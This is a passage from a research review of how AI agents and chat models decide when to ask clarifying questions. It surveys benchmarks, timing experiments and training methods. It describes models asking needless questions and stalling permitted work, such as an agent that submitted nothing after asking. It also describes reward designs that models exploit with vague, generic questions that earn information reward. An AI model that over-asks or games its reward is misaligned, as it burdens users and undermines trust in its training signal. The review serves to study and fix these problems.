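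People leave out what seems obvious, and sometimes they have not yet decided what they want. Zhang and Choi's factual questions come closer to this because people had asked them before anyone labelled them as ambiguous.

Trinh and colleagues check their deletions by running models on each task without letting them ask questions. They keep a task only if the models succeed at most 5% of the time. This removes harmless deletions, but it also leaves a test in which every task needs questions. A developer could use the rejected tasks that models reliably complete as controls.

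## How often current models ask too much or too little

LHAW includes 70 tasks that agents complete despite a missing detail, which makes it useful for detecting over-asking. Pu and colleagues built its 285 tasks from three older tests of agents: MCP-Atlas, where agents use a range of outside tools and services; TheAgentCompany, where they do office work in a simulated software company; and SWE-Bench Pro, where they repair real software. They chose tasks that leading models could do, at least in part, with complete instructions, and then removed information in four steps:

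1. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, picks out the pieces of information in the instructions. It rates how much harm a wrong value would do and how easily an agent could guess the right one.
2. The same model deletes one or two pieces and adjusts the wording so that the request still reads naturally.
3. Agents attempt each shortened task several times.
4. The researchers sort the tasks by the results.

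Agents failed every attempt on 121 tasks, which the paper calls *outcome-critical*. On 94 *divergent* tasks they succeeded at least once, but their attempts ended in different ways. On 70 *benign* tasks they reliably worked out what was missing. The researchers discarded tasks where the deletion left a different but complete request. For example, "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" is still a clear instruction without the age limit.

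Some of the expected questions in LHAW may be unnecessary. In one example, an agent has to use an attendance file and a list of salary rates to make a payroll spreadsheet with the columns "Name" and "Total Earnings". The instruction to calculate each employee's total earnings was deleted. The expected question is "What calculation should I perform with the attendance and salary data?", but the answer is clear from the column heading.

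### What agents gained by asking

Pu and colleagues ran each model on each task three times without any way to ask questions and three times with a tool that sent questions to a simulated user. In the table, a task counts as a success if at least one of the three attempts passed.

| Tasks | Model | Ask rate | Success without asking | Gain from asking (points) | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
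| MCP-Atlas | GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 32 | 0.07 |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% | 31 | 0.15 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% | 32 | 0.17 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46% | 26 | 0.16 |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | 21 | 0.15 |
| TheAgentCompany | GPT-5.2 | 87% | 34% | 6.5 | 0.04 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79% | 29% | 5.9 | 0.04 |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 48% | 32% | 7.1 | 0.08 |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 32% | 32% | 4.2 | 0.10 |
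| | Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 32% | 4.8 | 0.24 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.2 | 81% | 69% | 22 | 0.08 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 12% | 69% | 4 | 0.06 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 79% | 0 | 0 |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 73% | −1 | 0 |

On MCP-Atlas, the models' average success rate fell from 96% with complete instructions to 44% with details missing, but recovered to 73% when agents could ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked in nearly every run but gained about as much as the two Claude models, which asked less often.

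The smaller gains are less certain. Gemini 3 Flash asked no questions on SWE-Bench Pro, yet the average share of each task's checks it passed rose by 7 points between the two sets of runs. Changes of that size can evidently happen by chance, so the gains of 4 to 7 points on TheAgentCompany may not mean much. Gemini 3 Pro's gain of 0.24 per question, the highest in the table, comes from about four extra successes in 85 tasks.

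The makers of all five models have since released newer ones, so these rates describe models that are no longer current.

### GPT-5.2's extra questions

A language model then judged the runs in which an agent asked at least one question. The table shows how often the model found over-clarification, using the flags described earlier, and how often it found that the agent asked too little.

| Model | Runs with questions | Over-clarification | Under-clarification |
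|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 280 | 38% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 167 | 22% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 188 | 15% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153 | 12% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 132 | 8% | 31% |

GPT-5.2's share is probably high partly because two of the three flags can apply only when an agent asks more than one question. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 averaged 1.73 questions in the runs where it asked. The other models averaged between 1.05 and 1.11, so they could rarely trigger either flag. The last column understates needless guessing, because the judge did not see runs where an agent guessed without asking anything.

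The run counts also seem to conflict with the ask rates. The counts match the number of questions on MCP-Atlas, where each model had 300 runs, but 167 of 300 runs would give Claude Sonnet 4.5 an ask rate of 56%, not 73%. Pu and colleagues do not explain the difference, so the ask rates are best read as approximate.

GPT-5.2's habit of asking improved its results on SWE-Bench Pro, but only on the 31 outcome-critical tasks. It completed none of these without asking and 71% of them when it could ask. It completed each of the other 69 tasks at least once without asking. Its overall success rate rose from 69% to 91%, higher than the 88% it achieved with complete instructions, while no other model gained more than 4 points.

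GPT-5.2 asked a question in 81% of its runs, but only 31% of its runs were on outcome-critical tasks, so at least half of its runs included a question on a task it could complete without one. Some of those questions may still have made success more reliable, since the model needed only one success in three attempts to get credit for a task.

The 22-point gain may also be too high. GPT-5.2 scored exactly 0% on the 31 outcome-critical tasks and 100% on the rest, as one would expect if the researchers had sorted the tasks by the results of its runs. In that case, GPT-5.2 failed some of the 31 through bad luck and might have completed them on another attempt without asking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 45% of the same 31 without asking any questions, so the missing details were not always essential.

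### A waiting supervisor and a busy executive

Pu and colleagues reran the MCP-Atlas tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, each time adding a description of a different user to its instructions. The busy user mentioned earlier was one of these three users. The gain here is the increase in the average share of each task's checkpoints that the agent passed.

| Note about the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain from asking (points) | Gain per question |
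|---|---|---|---|
| Very busy; interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 | 0.13 |
| No note | 186 | 23.3 | 0.13 |
| Working on other things but available | 241 | 23.8 | 0.10 |
| Sitting with the agent, waiting to answer; do not guess | 266 | 25.6 | 0.09 |

Extra questions became less useful as their number rose. Removing the note about a busy user added 62 questions and 6.6 points, or 0.11 points per extra question. Adding a note about a waiting supervisor led to another 80 questions but only 2.3 more points, or 0.03 per extra question.

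The number of questions the model asked also depended on the task. It averaged 0.99 questions per run on outcome-critical tasks with the waiting supervisor, and 0.22 on benign tasks with the busy executive. The notes contained instructions, such as "Do not guess", as well as descriptions, so the experiment doesn't show whether a description of the user alone would have been enough.

### Newer models in a web browser

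*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, as agents that operate a web browser. Of the 74 tasks, 38 involve finding information on live websites, and 36 involve actions, such as ordering food or sending an email, on copies of real sites.

Each agent did every task five times, once with the original instruction and four times with a request from a simulated user. GPT-5.6-terra played the user, restating the instruction as a particular kind of person might. For instance, a retired user with little money might leave out the name of a website and add a price limit. The agent could ask up to five questions.

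| Model | Ask rate, information (restated / original) | Ask rate, actions (restated / original) | Questions | About something the user left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.0% / 21.1% | 53.5% / 25.0% | 158 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.8% / 7.9% | 49.3% / 27.8% | 122 | 27% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% / 5.3% | 40.3% / 25.0% | 96 | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.0% / 2.6% | 31.2% / 16.7% | 65 | 42% |
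| Qwen 3.8 27B | 3.3% / 0% | 27.1% / 13.9% | 64 | 23% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.6% / 2.6% | 22.9% / 8.3% | 55 | 36% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 3.3% / 5.3% | 16.7% / 8.3% | 31 | 10% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% / 0% | 6.4% / 0% | 9 | 33% |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.3% / 0% | 2.8% / 0% | 9 | 33% |

The original instructions contain what the task requires, so the rate at which a model asks questions about them is close to a false-ask rate. GPT-6 Astra asked on 17 of the 74 original tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 on 13. Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash asked on none. On information tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked almost as often with the original instruction as with a restated one that might leave things out. This suggests that its questions there did not depend much on what was missing.

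Of the 609 questions, 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, 53% were about one the user had already stated, and 23% did not concern any requirement. Some of the questions about stated requirements were warranted, because many of the simulated users had said they wanted to review the work before the agent sent or booked anything. In action tasks, agents asked questions in 78% of the runs where the user had requested a review, mostly to confirm, and in 16% of the runs where the user had told them to go ahead. The needless share of the 609 questions was therefore probably between 23% and 76%, and the paper's categories don't narrow it further.

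The split between stated and omitted requirements also depends on a difficult judgement. Two people checked a sample of the judge model's labels for whether a user had raised a requirement, and they agreed with 88% and 85% of them. But the judge had labelled most requirements as raised, so much of that agreement could be chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.47 and 0.20.

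Asking about a missing requirement did not always lead agents to meet it. When they asked about something the user had left out, they met that requirement in 14 of 20 cases on action tasks but only 10 of 33 on information tasks. In 1,230 runs, agents did worse on a restated request than on the original. In 60% of these runs, they acted on what the user said and still got it wrong. Only 17% of the runs lost points solely on things the user had never mentioned, so failing to ask was not the main problem.

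### When the answer makes things worse

Li and colleagues found that 78% of the simulated users' answers added details that were not in the task and 9% contradicted it. Runs with a contradictory answer scored an average of 0.14 out of 1, compared with 0.29 for other runs in which the agent asked questions. In one task, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and all four runs failed. The run with the original instruction passed because the agent didn't ask.

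To test whether more questions would help, the researchers ran GPT-6 Astra again and required it to ask at least one question before acting. Its average score on restated requests went from 0.434 to 0.421, which could be due to chance, and its runs took about nine more steps. On the 36 action tasks with the original instruction, its score fell from 0.583 to 0.472. It failed five tasks it had previously passed and passed one it had previously failed. In the five new failures, the simulated user had added a condition, such as wanting to confirm by message before hiring someone, and the agent followed it and submitted nothing.

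A real user would be less likely to contradict their own request, so these losses are partly due to the simulation. But real people make mistakes too, as the shoppers described earlier did, so a needless question can lead them to replace correct information with a wrong answer.

### Questions that come late

How often an agent asks doesn't show whether it asks in time. Gulati and colleagues gave three models a tool for asking questions and ran each for 100 sessions on TheAgentCompany tasks with details missing. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52% of its sessions, 89 in total. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked one question in each of 23% of its sessions, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. On average, GPT-5.2 first asked 43% of the way through its work and Claude halfway through.

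In a separate experiment, the researchers supplied the missing information at set points in the work and did not let the agents ask questions. They based the timing on the number of actions the model took when it had complete instructions. The table shows the results for MCP-Atlas when the missing information was the goal of the task or an input, such as which data to use.

| When the agent received the information | Success, goal missing | Success, input missing |
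|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the work | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An agent that learns its goal late has already done much of its work wrong. Information about inputs loses value more slowly than information about the goal, perhaps because agents can find some of it themselves. An early question about a file or a database is therefore more likely to be needless than one about the goal.

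Gulati and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusions that none of the models asks at the best time and that information arriving in the second half of the work does more harm than good. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents that learned the goal after 90% of the work succeeded on 71% of tasks, compared with 46% for agents that never learned it. The models' own questions came from TheAgentCompany, where the timing of goal information made no reliable difference because agents seldom succeeded even with complete instructions. GPT-5.2 completed only 3% of its sessions there and Claude 11%, so those sessions can't show whether asking earlier would have changed the outcome.

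### Evidence of needless guessing

Outside agent tests, studies more often find that models ask too little. *Knowing but Not Showing* gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of which people had marked as ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer the same questions, the models typically gave an answer in more than 95% of their replies. The Claude models asked clarifying questions most often, but on no more than about 5% of the ambiguous questions. The models asked even less often when given relevant Wikipedia passages.

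The gap is real, but it probably overstates how much the models know and how often they should have asked. Most of them called many clear questions ambiguous, and a model that labels nearly everything ambiguous will catch most of the ambiguous questions without understanding them. Many of the ambiguous questions have one likely reading, which makes a direct answer reasonable. All ten models are old (the newest is GPT-4.1), so the experiment is weak evidence about current ones.

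*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) tested newer open models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, on planning puzzles such as stacking blocks in a certain order. Each model received some of the user's goals and had to work out the rest from the plan the user expected it to follow. None of the models asked a question. Qwen 3.5, the best of them, listed exactly the right goals in 12% to 52% of problems, depending on the puzzle type. Some of the models' wrong answers included goals the user didn't have.

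The researchers prompted the models to name the goals in a single step, which left no natural place for a question. In a second experiment, they told the models to ask questions first, and a simulated user answered. This greatly improved the results for some types of puzzle, so at least some of the earlier guesses were needless.

Evidence from everyday use also suggests that models guess at vague requests. Yijia Shao, Diyi Yang and three colleagues at Stanford analysed 249,834 conversations from usage data that Anthropic had opened to outside researchers. Illingworth (2026), in *I Scold My AI. I Would Fail A Student For That*, a newsletter article about their study, reports that something went wrong in 49.7% of the conversations. He attributes 19.4% of the trouble to users, who mostly said too little, and 38.6% to the model. Most often both contributed. Someone made a vague request, the model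 guessed, and they continued from the guess. If the two percentages are shares of the conversations that ran into trouble, which best fits his account, the remaining 42% had a joint cause.

This is the largest body of evidence on the subject, but it doesn't measure how many of the guesses were needless. Users tried to repair the problem 78.7% of the time, and correcting a guess in one message may take no more effort than answering a question. Illingworth's account doesn't include a count of needless questions for comparison. The study also excluded agents, whose wrong guesses tend to be harder to undo.

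### Models, tasks and instructions

Models differ fairly consistently in how often they ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked most often in all three parts of LHAW and in the sessions run by Gulati and colleagues, and a Gemini model always asked least. The difference seems to persist in newer versions, since GPT-6 Astra asked the most questions in PersonaCUABench and Gemini 3.8 Flash was one of the two models that asked the fewest. This suggests that the difference comes from how each company trains its models.

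This may apply only to agents, though. In the chat test by Luo and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept asking questions after most users had declined to say more.

How often a model asks depends heavily on the task, so it can be misleading to say that a model asks too much or too little without naming the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 79% of LHAW's office runs but only 11% of its programming runs, where it had the highest success rate without asking and asking didn't improve its results. Agents may be able to settle more doubts on their own in programming, where they can read the surrounding files and run tests. Claude Opus 5.5 asked in 49% of its action runs with restated requests and 12% of its information runs.

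Instructions matter about as much. LHAW gave its agents a note saying that the task might be missing critical information and that they should use the tool to ask for it. Gulati and colleagues recorded much lower ask rates on a smaller selection of the same office tasks: 52% compared with LHAW's 87% for GPT-5.2, 23% compared with 79% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 0% compared with 32% for Gemini 3 Flash. The note and the choice of tasks may each explain some of the difference.

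Instructions that don't mention questions can also make a model ask more. Pu and colleagues compared ways of prompting GPT-5.2 on the office tasks. With the standard prompt, it asked in 58% of runs on benign tasks and 74% of runs on outcome-critical ones, so it distinguished them to some extent. When the prompt required it to write a plan before acting, it asked in 88% of benign runs and 77% of outcome-critical ones. Planning may have drawn its attention to gaps it would otherwise have filled without trouble. There were only 15 benign tasks, so the exact figures are uncertain, but developers who add a planning step to an agent should check whether it asks more as a result.

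## How training to ask questions overshoots

Most of the evidence on why models ask too much comes from researchers who trained small models to ask clarifying questions and measured the results. In this section, a request is *unclear* if it needs one and *clear* if it doesn't. Training overshoots when it teaches a model to ask about unclear requests but also raises its false-ask rate.

### Where the false-ask rate rose and where it didn't

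*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) reports a case of overshooting. The researchers trained two Qwen 2.5 models on PACIFIC, a set of conversations about company accounts. A typical unclear question asks for a product's sales without giving a year, when the table lists two. They first fine-tuned the models on example conversations, after which neither model asked for clarification. They then used reinforcement learning with extra rewards for asking, a method they call CIGAsk. The larger model's answers improved from 0.58 to 0.80, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the correct answer, but it also began asking for clarification on 26% of clear questions.

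In *Clarification Is Not Enough*, Su and Healey (2026) used fine-tuning alone on the same data and found almost no overshoot. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) describes a model that had to work out what a phrase in a dialogue referred to. Before training, the model often asked when only one reading was possible, but training stopped this. The table also includes the small Qwen model from *When and What to Ask*, described earlier.

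| Training | Asked on unclear requests (before → after) | Asked on clear requests (before → after) |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, small Qwen (*When and What to Ask*) | 64.7% → 94.1% | 0% → 37.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, Qwen 2.5 3B (Li, Wu and Meng) | 0% → 53.9% | 0% → 17.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, Qwen 2.5 7B (Li, Wu and Meng) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 26.0% |
| Fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B (Su and Healey) | 0.3% → 68.1% | 0.15% → 1.3% |
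| Fine-tuning, Qwen 2.5 7B (Su and Healey) | 5.3% → 71.3% | 2.7% → 0.9% |
| Best-known policy for the dialogue task (*When to Ask, When to Answer*) | 26.1% → 100% | 51.9% → 0% |

Overshoot is therefore a documented result of some training methods, but it isn't inevitable. The three cases are small, and the first probably used only eight clear tasks. None involves a large commercial model, so they don't establish why a model like GPT-5.2 asks as many questions as it does.

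The size of the overshoot depends on the baseline. Li, Wu and Meng use fine-tuned models that never asked as their baseline. When they told the original 7B model to choose between asking and answering, it asked on 41% of clear questions and 33% of unclear ones. Reinforcement learning lowered the false-ask rate relative to that prompted model. But because only about 16% of PACIFIC's questions are unclear, roughly 60% of the questions the trained model asks would still be needless. For Su and Healey's two models, that share is below 10%.

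Su and Healey's models had a different weakness. When they correctly chose to ask about an unclear question, Llama went on to give the right answer only 28% of the time and Qwen 18%. Some of these failures began with the wrong question, since the simulated user gave no useful reply to those. A user who answers such a model has gone to some trouble for little benefit, and the false-ask rate doesn't count it. (The paper's text describes Qwen's accuracy on clear questions as falling slightly, but its table shows a rise.)

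### How rewards set the threshold for asking

Suppose a developer trains a model with a reward for asking. Asking earns $b$ on an unclear request and loses $c$ on a clear one, compared with answering at once. Leave aside the score for the answer itself. If the model gives a request a probability $q$ of being unclear, asking earns $qb - (1-q)c$ on average and answering earns 0. A policy that maximises the reward therefore asks when

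$$qb > (1-q)c, \quad \text{which is the same as} \quad q > \frac{c}{b+c}.$$

If $b$ and $c$ are both 1, the model should ask when the chance that the request is unclear is above 50%. If $b$ is 1 and $c$ is 0.1, the threshold drops to about 9%. Given 100 requests that each have a 10% chance of being unclear, that model asks on all of them. It gains 10 for the needed questions and loses 9 for the 90 needless ones, a net gain of 1. If asking on a clear request carries no penalty, the model should ask whenever there is any chance that the request is unclear.

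CIGAsk penalizes needless questions, but only lightly. The model gains 0.3 for asking when a question is unclear and loses 0.3 for failing to ask, so $b$ is 0.6. It loses 0.3 for asking when a question is clear and gets nothing for answering directly, so $c$ is 0.3. Asking therefore has the higher expected reward whenever the chance that the question is unclear exceeds 0.3 ÷ 0.9, or 33%. This threshold would have been 50% if the researchers had also given 0.3 for correctly answering without asking. They chose not to because they wanted only asking about unclear questions to earn a bonus.

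The score for the answer lowers the threshold further, because asking a question usually improves the answer to an unclear request and does little for a clear one. If asking raised the answer's score by 0.5 on unclear requests, $b$ would be 1.1 and the threshold 21%. CIGAsk also rewards each question according to how much the user's reply raises a separate model's estimate of the correct answer. Before rescaling, a question can earn up to 0.6 this way and lose at most 0.15.

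These thresholds assume a model that maximises its reward exactly, which real training only approximates. CIGAsk uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model makes several attempts at the same request and training favours those that score above the group's average. GRPO also divides each attempt's difference from that average by the spread of scores in the group. If the attempts differ only in the bonus for asking, a gap of 0.6 then counts the same as a gap of 0.3, which would push the threshold back towards 50%.

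Still, an experiment supports the idea that the rewards caused the overshoot. When Li, Wu and Meng trained the 7B model without the two extra rewards, it asked for clarification on 3.5% of clear questions and 8.7% of unclear ones. With both rewards, it asked on 26.0% of clear questions and 87.3% of unclear ones. Because both rates rose, the experiment doesn't show that the developers could have increased needed questions without also increasing needless ones.

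The reward in *When and What to Ask* favors asking even more. Before the final turn, a model loses 2.0 for answering too soon and 0.8 for a question that covers none of the missing details. It gains 0.8 for a question that covers at least one and 1.0 for a question that covers them all. A model that can't tell what is missing therefore scores higher at that turn by asking a useless question than by answering. The researchers derived this reward from the list of missing details that accompanies each altered request, and a clear request has no such list. The reward's design is consistent with the rise in the model's false-ask rate, but the researchers didn't test other rewards to see whether this one caused it.

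### Training on too many unclear requests

The chance that a given request is unclear depends partly on how common unclear requests are. A model trained mostly on unclear requests may therefore overestimate that chance in use, where most requests are clear.

In an invented example, 80% of the training requests are unclear, but only 10% of users' requests are. The model has to infer whether a request is unclear from whether it looks complete, doubtful or incomplete.

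| How the request looks | Share of unclear requests | Share of clear requests | Chance of being unclear, in training | Chance of being unclear, in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 10% | 70% | 36% | 1.6% |
| Doubtful | 30% | 25% | 83% | 12% |
| Incomplete | 60% | 5% | 98% | 57% |

With $b$ and $c$ both at 1, the model learns to ask about requests that look doubtful or incomplete, because more than half of each kind need a question in training. For every 1,000 training requests, it asks 780 questions, of which 60 (8%) are needless. For every 1,000 requests from users, it asks 360 questions, of which 270 (75%) are needless. Its false-ask rate is 30% in both settings, so a developer who checked only that figure would see no change.

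The best policy for these users asks only when a request looks incomplete. It asks 105 questions, 45 of them needless, and makes 40 needless guesses. Under the reward the developer used in training, it scores 15, while the trained model scores −180. If $c$ were 0.1, the trained model would ask even more needless questions, because every kind of request would be above the 9% threshold in training. It would ask about all 1,000 requests, 900 of which are clear.

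The arithmetic is sound, but the evidence that this happens in practice is weak. Su and Healey tested something close to this with fine-tuning. They had GPT-4o write three further exchanges for each training conversation, and varied the share in which the assistant asked a question from 10% to 90%. The trained models' false-ask rate stayed between 0.8% and 2.3%, with no upward trend, and they asked on 70% to 80% of unclear turns.

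This may be because the original conversations, which were mostly clear, remained in the training data. It may also be because unclear questions in PACIFIC tend to be easy to recognise, since they leave out a year or a category that the table requires. In the invented example, the harm comes from requests that look doubtful. When the wording plainly shows whether something is missing, the training mix hardly matters. Requests to a general assistant are probably harder to sort into clear and unclear.

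Training can also overshoot when most of the requests are clear. Li, Wu and Meng trained their models on PACIFIC in its original proportions, with 84% of the questions clear, and the false-ask rate still rose.

### Simulated users who answer for free

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* that models trained with simulated users asked too little when they could choose. One would expect such models to ask as much as they can, because questions to a simulated user don't lower their reward unless the developer adds a penalty.

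The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to ask clarifying questions about image requests. They started with long descriptions of photographs, split each into at least 20 details, hid between 1 and 15 of them, and had a language model rewrite the rest as a short request. Qwen3-8B questioned a simulated user who knew the full description, then wrote its own description for an image generator. It was rewarded for the share of hidden details its description contained, with no penalty for asking questions.

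They trained one version with a patient user who answered every question, and another with an impatient user who could stop at any point and became more likely to as the questions continued. In tests with a patient user and one question per hidden detail, the untrained model recovered 27.7% of the details, the one trained with the patient user 78.2%, and the one trained with the impatient user 76.4%.

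In another test, the models could stop asking questions at any point, up to a limit of twice the number of hidden details, which was about 8.6 per request. With a patient user, the patient-trained model asked 1.9 fewer questions than there were hidden details, and the impatient-trained model asked 4.8 fewer. With an impatient user, the shortfalls were smaller, at 0.5 and 2.3, and the 0.5 shortfall could have been due to chance. Across these tests, the models recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer of the hidden details than when they had to ask a set number of questions.

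This is good evidence that training without a penalty for asking doesn't automatically produce a model that asks without end. It is weaker evidence about over-clarification, because the researchers fixed the number of questions during training, so the models never practised deciding when to stop and no reward encouraged them to keep asking. Every simulated request also lacked some information, so the test could not detect needless questions about complete requests. The models might ask too few questions about incomplete requests and still ask needlessly about complete ones. Training also made the models ask more questions than the untrained model, which rarely asked when it had the choice.

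A study with 76 people had a similar limitation, because the assistant kept asking questions until the participant stopped it or it reached 15. People answered an average of 2.8 questions from the patient-trained assistant and 4.9 from the untrained one, and the trained assistant's images were closer to the target. Rounds with the trained assistant were also shorter, averaging 440 seconds instead of 534. The study shows that the model learned to ask better questions, but it didn't test whether the model could decide when to stop.

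Reinforcement learning can also produce too few questions by accident. In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, models trained with GRPO kept asking questions in every training run, but in one run the model stopped asking a second question after about 8,000 practice dialogues, although some dialogues needed two or three. Another method, BACE, avoided both errors almost completely. In all five of its runs, over 99% of the model's decisions followed the rule of asking while more than one candidate remained. That rule is simple because the task has a list of candidates to count, unlike most requests to an assistant.

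### Vague questions that earn information

Some developers reward a model for the information its questions bring in. A vague question such as "Could you tell me more?" may then score well, because the user writes a long reply that changes what the model does next. The user has to guess what the model needs.

Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, checked whether their own training method had this fault. InfoPO works out a reward for each turn of a conversation in three steps:

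1. It takes the action the agent chose after receiving a reply, and calculates how probable the model found it.
2. It replaces the reply with the words "No information found" and calculates the probability of the same action again.
3. It rewards the turn by the difference between the two log-probabilities, averaged over the words (strictly, the tokens) of the action.

InfoPO combines this information reward with a reward for completing the task. The model attempts each task five times. If all five attempts score the same, the task reward can't separate good attempts from bad ones, so InfoPO gives the information reward its greatest weight. As the scores spread out, a *variance gate* reduces that weight.

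To check for vague questions, the researchers separated targeted questions, which asked for a particular item such as an order number, from generic ones, such as "How can I help you today?" They then looked at the 10% of turns with the highest information reward, with and without the gate.

| | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted questions among the top 10% of turns | 58.8% | 32.3% |
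| Generic questions among the top 10% of turns | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Average information reward, targeted question | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Average information reward, generic question | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Average turns per conversation | 10.4 | 13.5 |

Without the gate, a generic question earned slightly more reward than a targeted one, and conversations were 30% longer. This is the most direct test of the mechanism, and it shows that a reward for information can favour vague questions when it isn't tied closely enough to the task. The gate greatly reduced the problem, but a generic question still earned more than half as much as a targeted one.

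The test doesn't directly measure needless questions, because a generic question may be the only sensible one if the user has said almost nothing, and some of the extra turns may have been actions rather than questions. Too much weight on information also hurt the agent's performance, which was stable when the maximum weight was between 0.1 and 0.5 but fell sharply at 2.0. With no task reward, the Qwen 2.5 model averaged 0.31 across the tests, compared with 0.46 for full InfoPO and 0.27 before training.

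The information reward has the advantage of giving little credit for repetition. In a test of customer-service agents, turns that the researchers classed as meaningless, including repeated questions, received an average reward of 0.017, compared with 0.38 for good turns.

Pranav M R and colleagues looked for a similar fault in their image assistants and found a milder one. They had told the simulated user to answer only what the assistant asked, so a vague question should have drawn out little information. According to a judge model, the simulated user volunteered only 1% of the hidden details in its answers to the patient-trained assistant. The assistant had asked for 18% specifically and 81% by topic, naming the object but not the property. Training had also made its questions longer, and 31% of the answers it received contained two or more hidden details. If the reward counts questions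 but not words, a model can learn to fit more into each question. Other developers guard against generic questions directly. Vijayvargiya and colleagues, for example, filter out sets of questions that are too similar across different software bugs.

### What raters prefer

Human ratings could teach a model to over-ask if raters see questions as a sign of care. The evidence is indirect. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people who had answered questions were more satisfied with the assistant, and they agreed with the faulty paragraph of a reply 66% of the time, compared with 57% for people who had not. If such people rated whole conversations, they might score the ones with questions higher than the answers deserved. But the experiment didn't train a model on its ratings, and raters often judge conversations they took no part in.

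Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suggest that ratings usually have the opposite effect and discourage questions. Raters typically compare possible next replies, and a clarifying question looks incomplete beside a full answer, even one that assumes too much. This would explain why the chat models in *Knowing but Not Showing* rarely asked, even when they could recognise a question as ambiguous, though Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this is speculation. Both accounts could be right if raters who see only the next reply prefer answers and people who see the whole conversation prefer questions.

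Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to judge a question by what happens after the user replies:

1. They take a factual question for which several people have recorded answers, and treat each answer as what one simulated user wants.
2. The model produces several possible replies, some of them clarifying questions and some direct answers.
3. Each simulated user responds to each clarifying question according to the answer they want, and the model then gives that user a final answer.
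4. Each reply's score is the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted. A direct answer is the same for everyone.
5. Training favours the reply with the higher score. If a question and a direct answer tie, it favours the direct answer.

The tie rule is how the method handles clear requests. If all the users want the same answer and the model knows it, answering directly satisfies everyone. Asking a question can at best tie with that, and the rule settles ties in favor of the direct answer.

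The rule does little to discourage asking, however, because it applies only to exact ties. Suppose four of five users want one answer and the fifth wants another. A direct answer satisfies 80% of them and a good question satisfies all five, so training favours the question even though four people have to answer it needlessly. In terms of the threshold, $c$ is barely above zero. A clear request can also look unclear, because some recorded answers in the training data differ only in format. And since the simulated user knows the answer they want, their reply might hint at it. A question would then score higher than a wrong direct answer on a clear request without resolving any real ambiguity.

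In tests with three small models, the method improved how well answers matched what different users wanted by 4% to 5% over training on ordinary ratings. The models' decisions about when to ask were also 3% more accurate. The test set had 1,172 ambiguous questions and 788 clear ones, so the gain in accuracy doesn't show that the models asked for clarification on fewer of the clear ones.

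## Training rewards that charge for needless questions

Some of the rewards in the previous section led models to ask about clear requests because needless questions carried little or no penalty. One remedy is to lower the reward each time the model asks a question. Researchers tried this before today's language models existed, and later methods mostly try to penalize needless questions without also discouraging needed ones.

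### A fixed price for every question

Li, Miller and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions*, trained a small program, the "student", to answer a "teacher's" questions about films. Before answering, the student could ask one question, for example to find out what a misspelled question meant. It received a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Asking a question subtracted a fixed penalty, which the researchers varied between 0 and 2 to represent how patient the teacher was.

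The reward for a right answer is 2 higher than for a wrong one, so the student should ask a question only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than half the penalty for asking. With a penalty of 0.5, the question must raise that chance by more than 25 percentage points. With a penalty of 2, even a question that takes the student from certain failure to certain success only breaks even.

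Broadly, the trained students that faced misspelled questions or lacked the relevant facts always asked when the penalty for asking was low. As the penalty rose, they asked less and their accuracy fell. A student that could already understand the teacher had no need to ask about spelling. But in a task where students could ask for the answer itself, even the well-informed student did so when the penalty was low.

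Gao, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *DialFRED*, applied a fixed price to a simulated household robot. It receives an instruction such as "Open the microwave" and can ask where an object is, what it looks like or which way to turn. A program that can read the simulator's data answers the questions. The reward is

$$R = 1.0 \times \text{success} - 0.01 \times \text{steps} - 0.05 \times \text{questions} - 0.1 \times \text{invalid questions},$$

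where an invalid question is one the program can't answer, such as what an irrelevant object looks like. If a question doesn't change the number of steps, the robot should ask it only if it raises the chance of success by more than 5 points. If the answer also saves three steps, 2 points are enough to break even.

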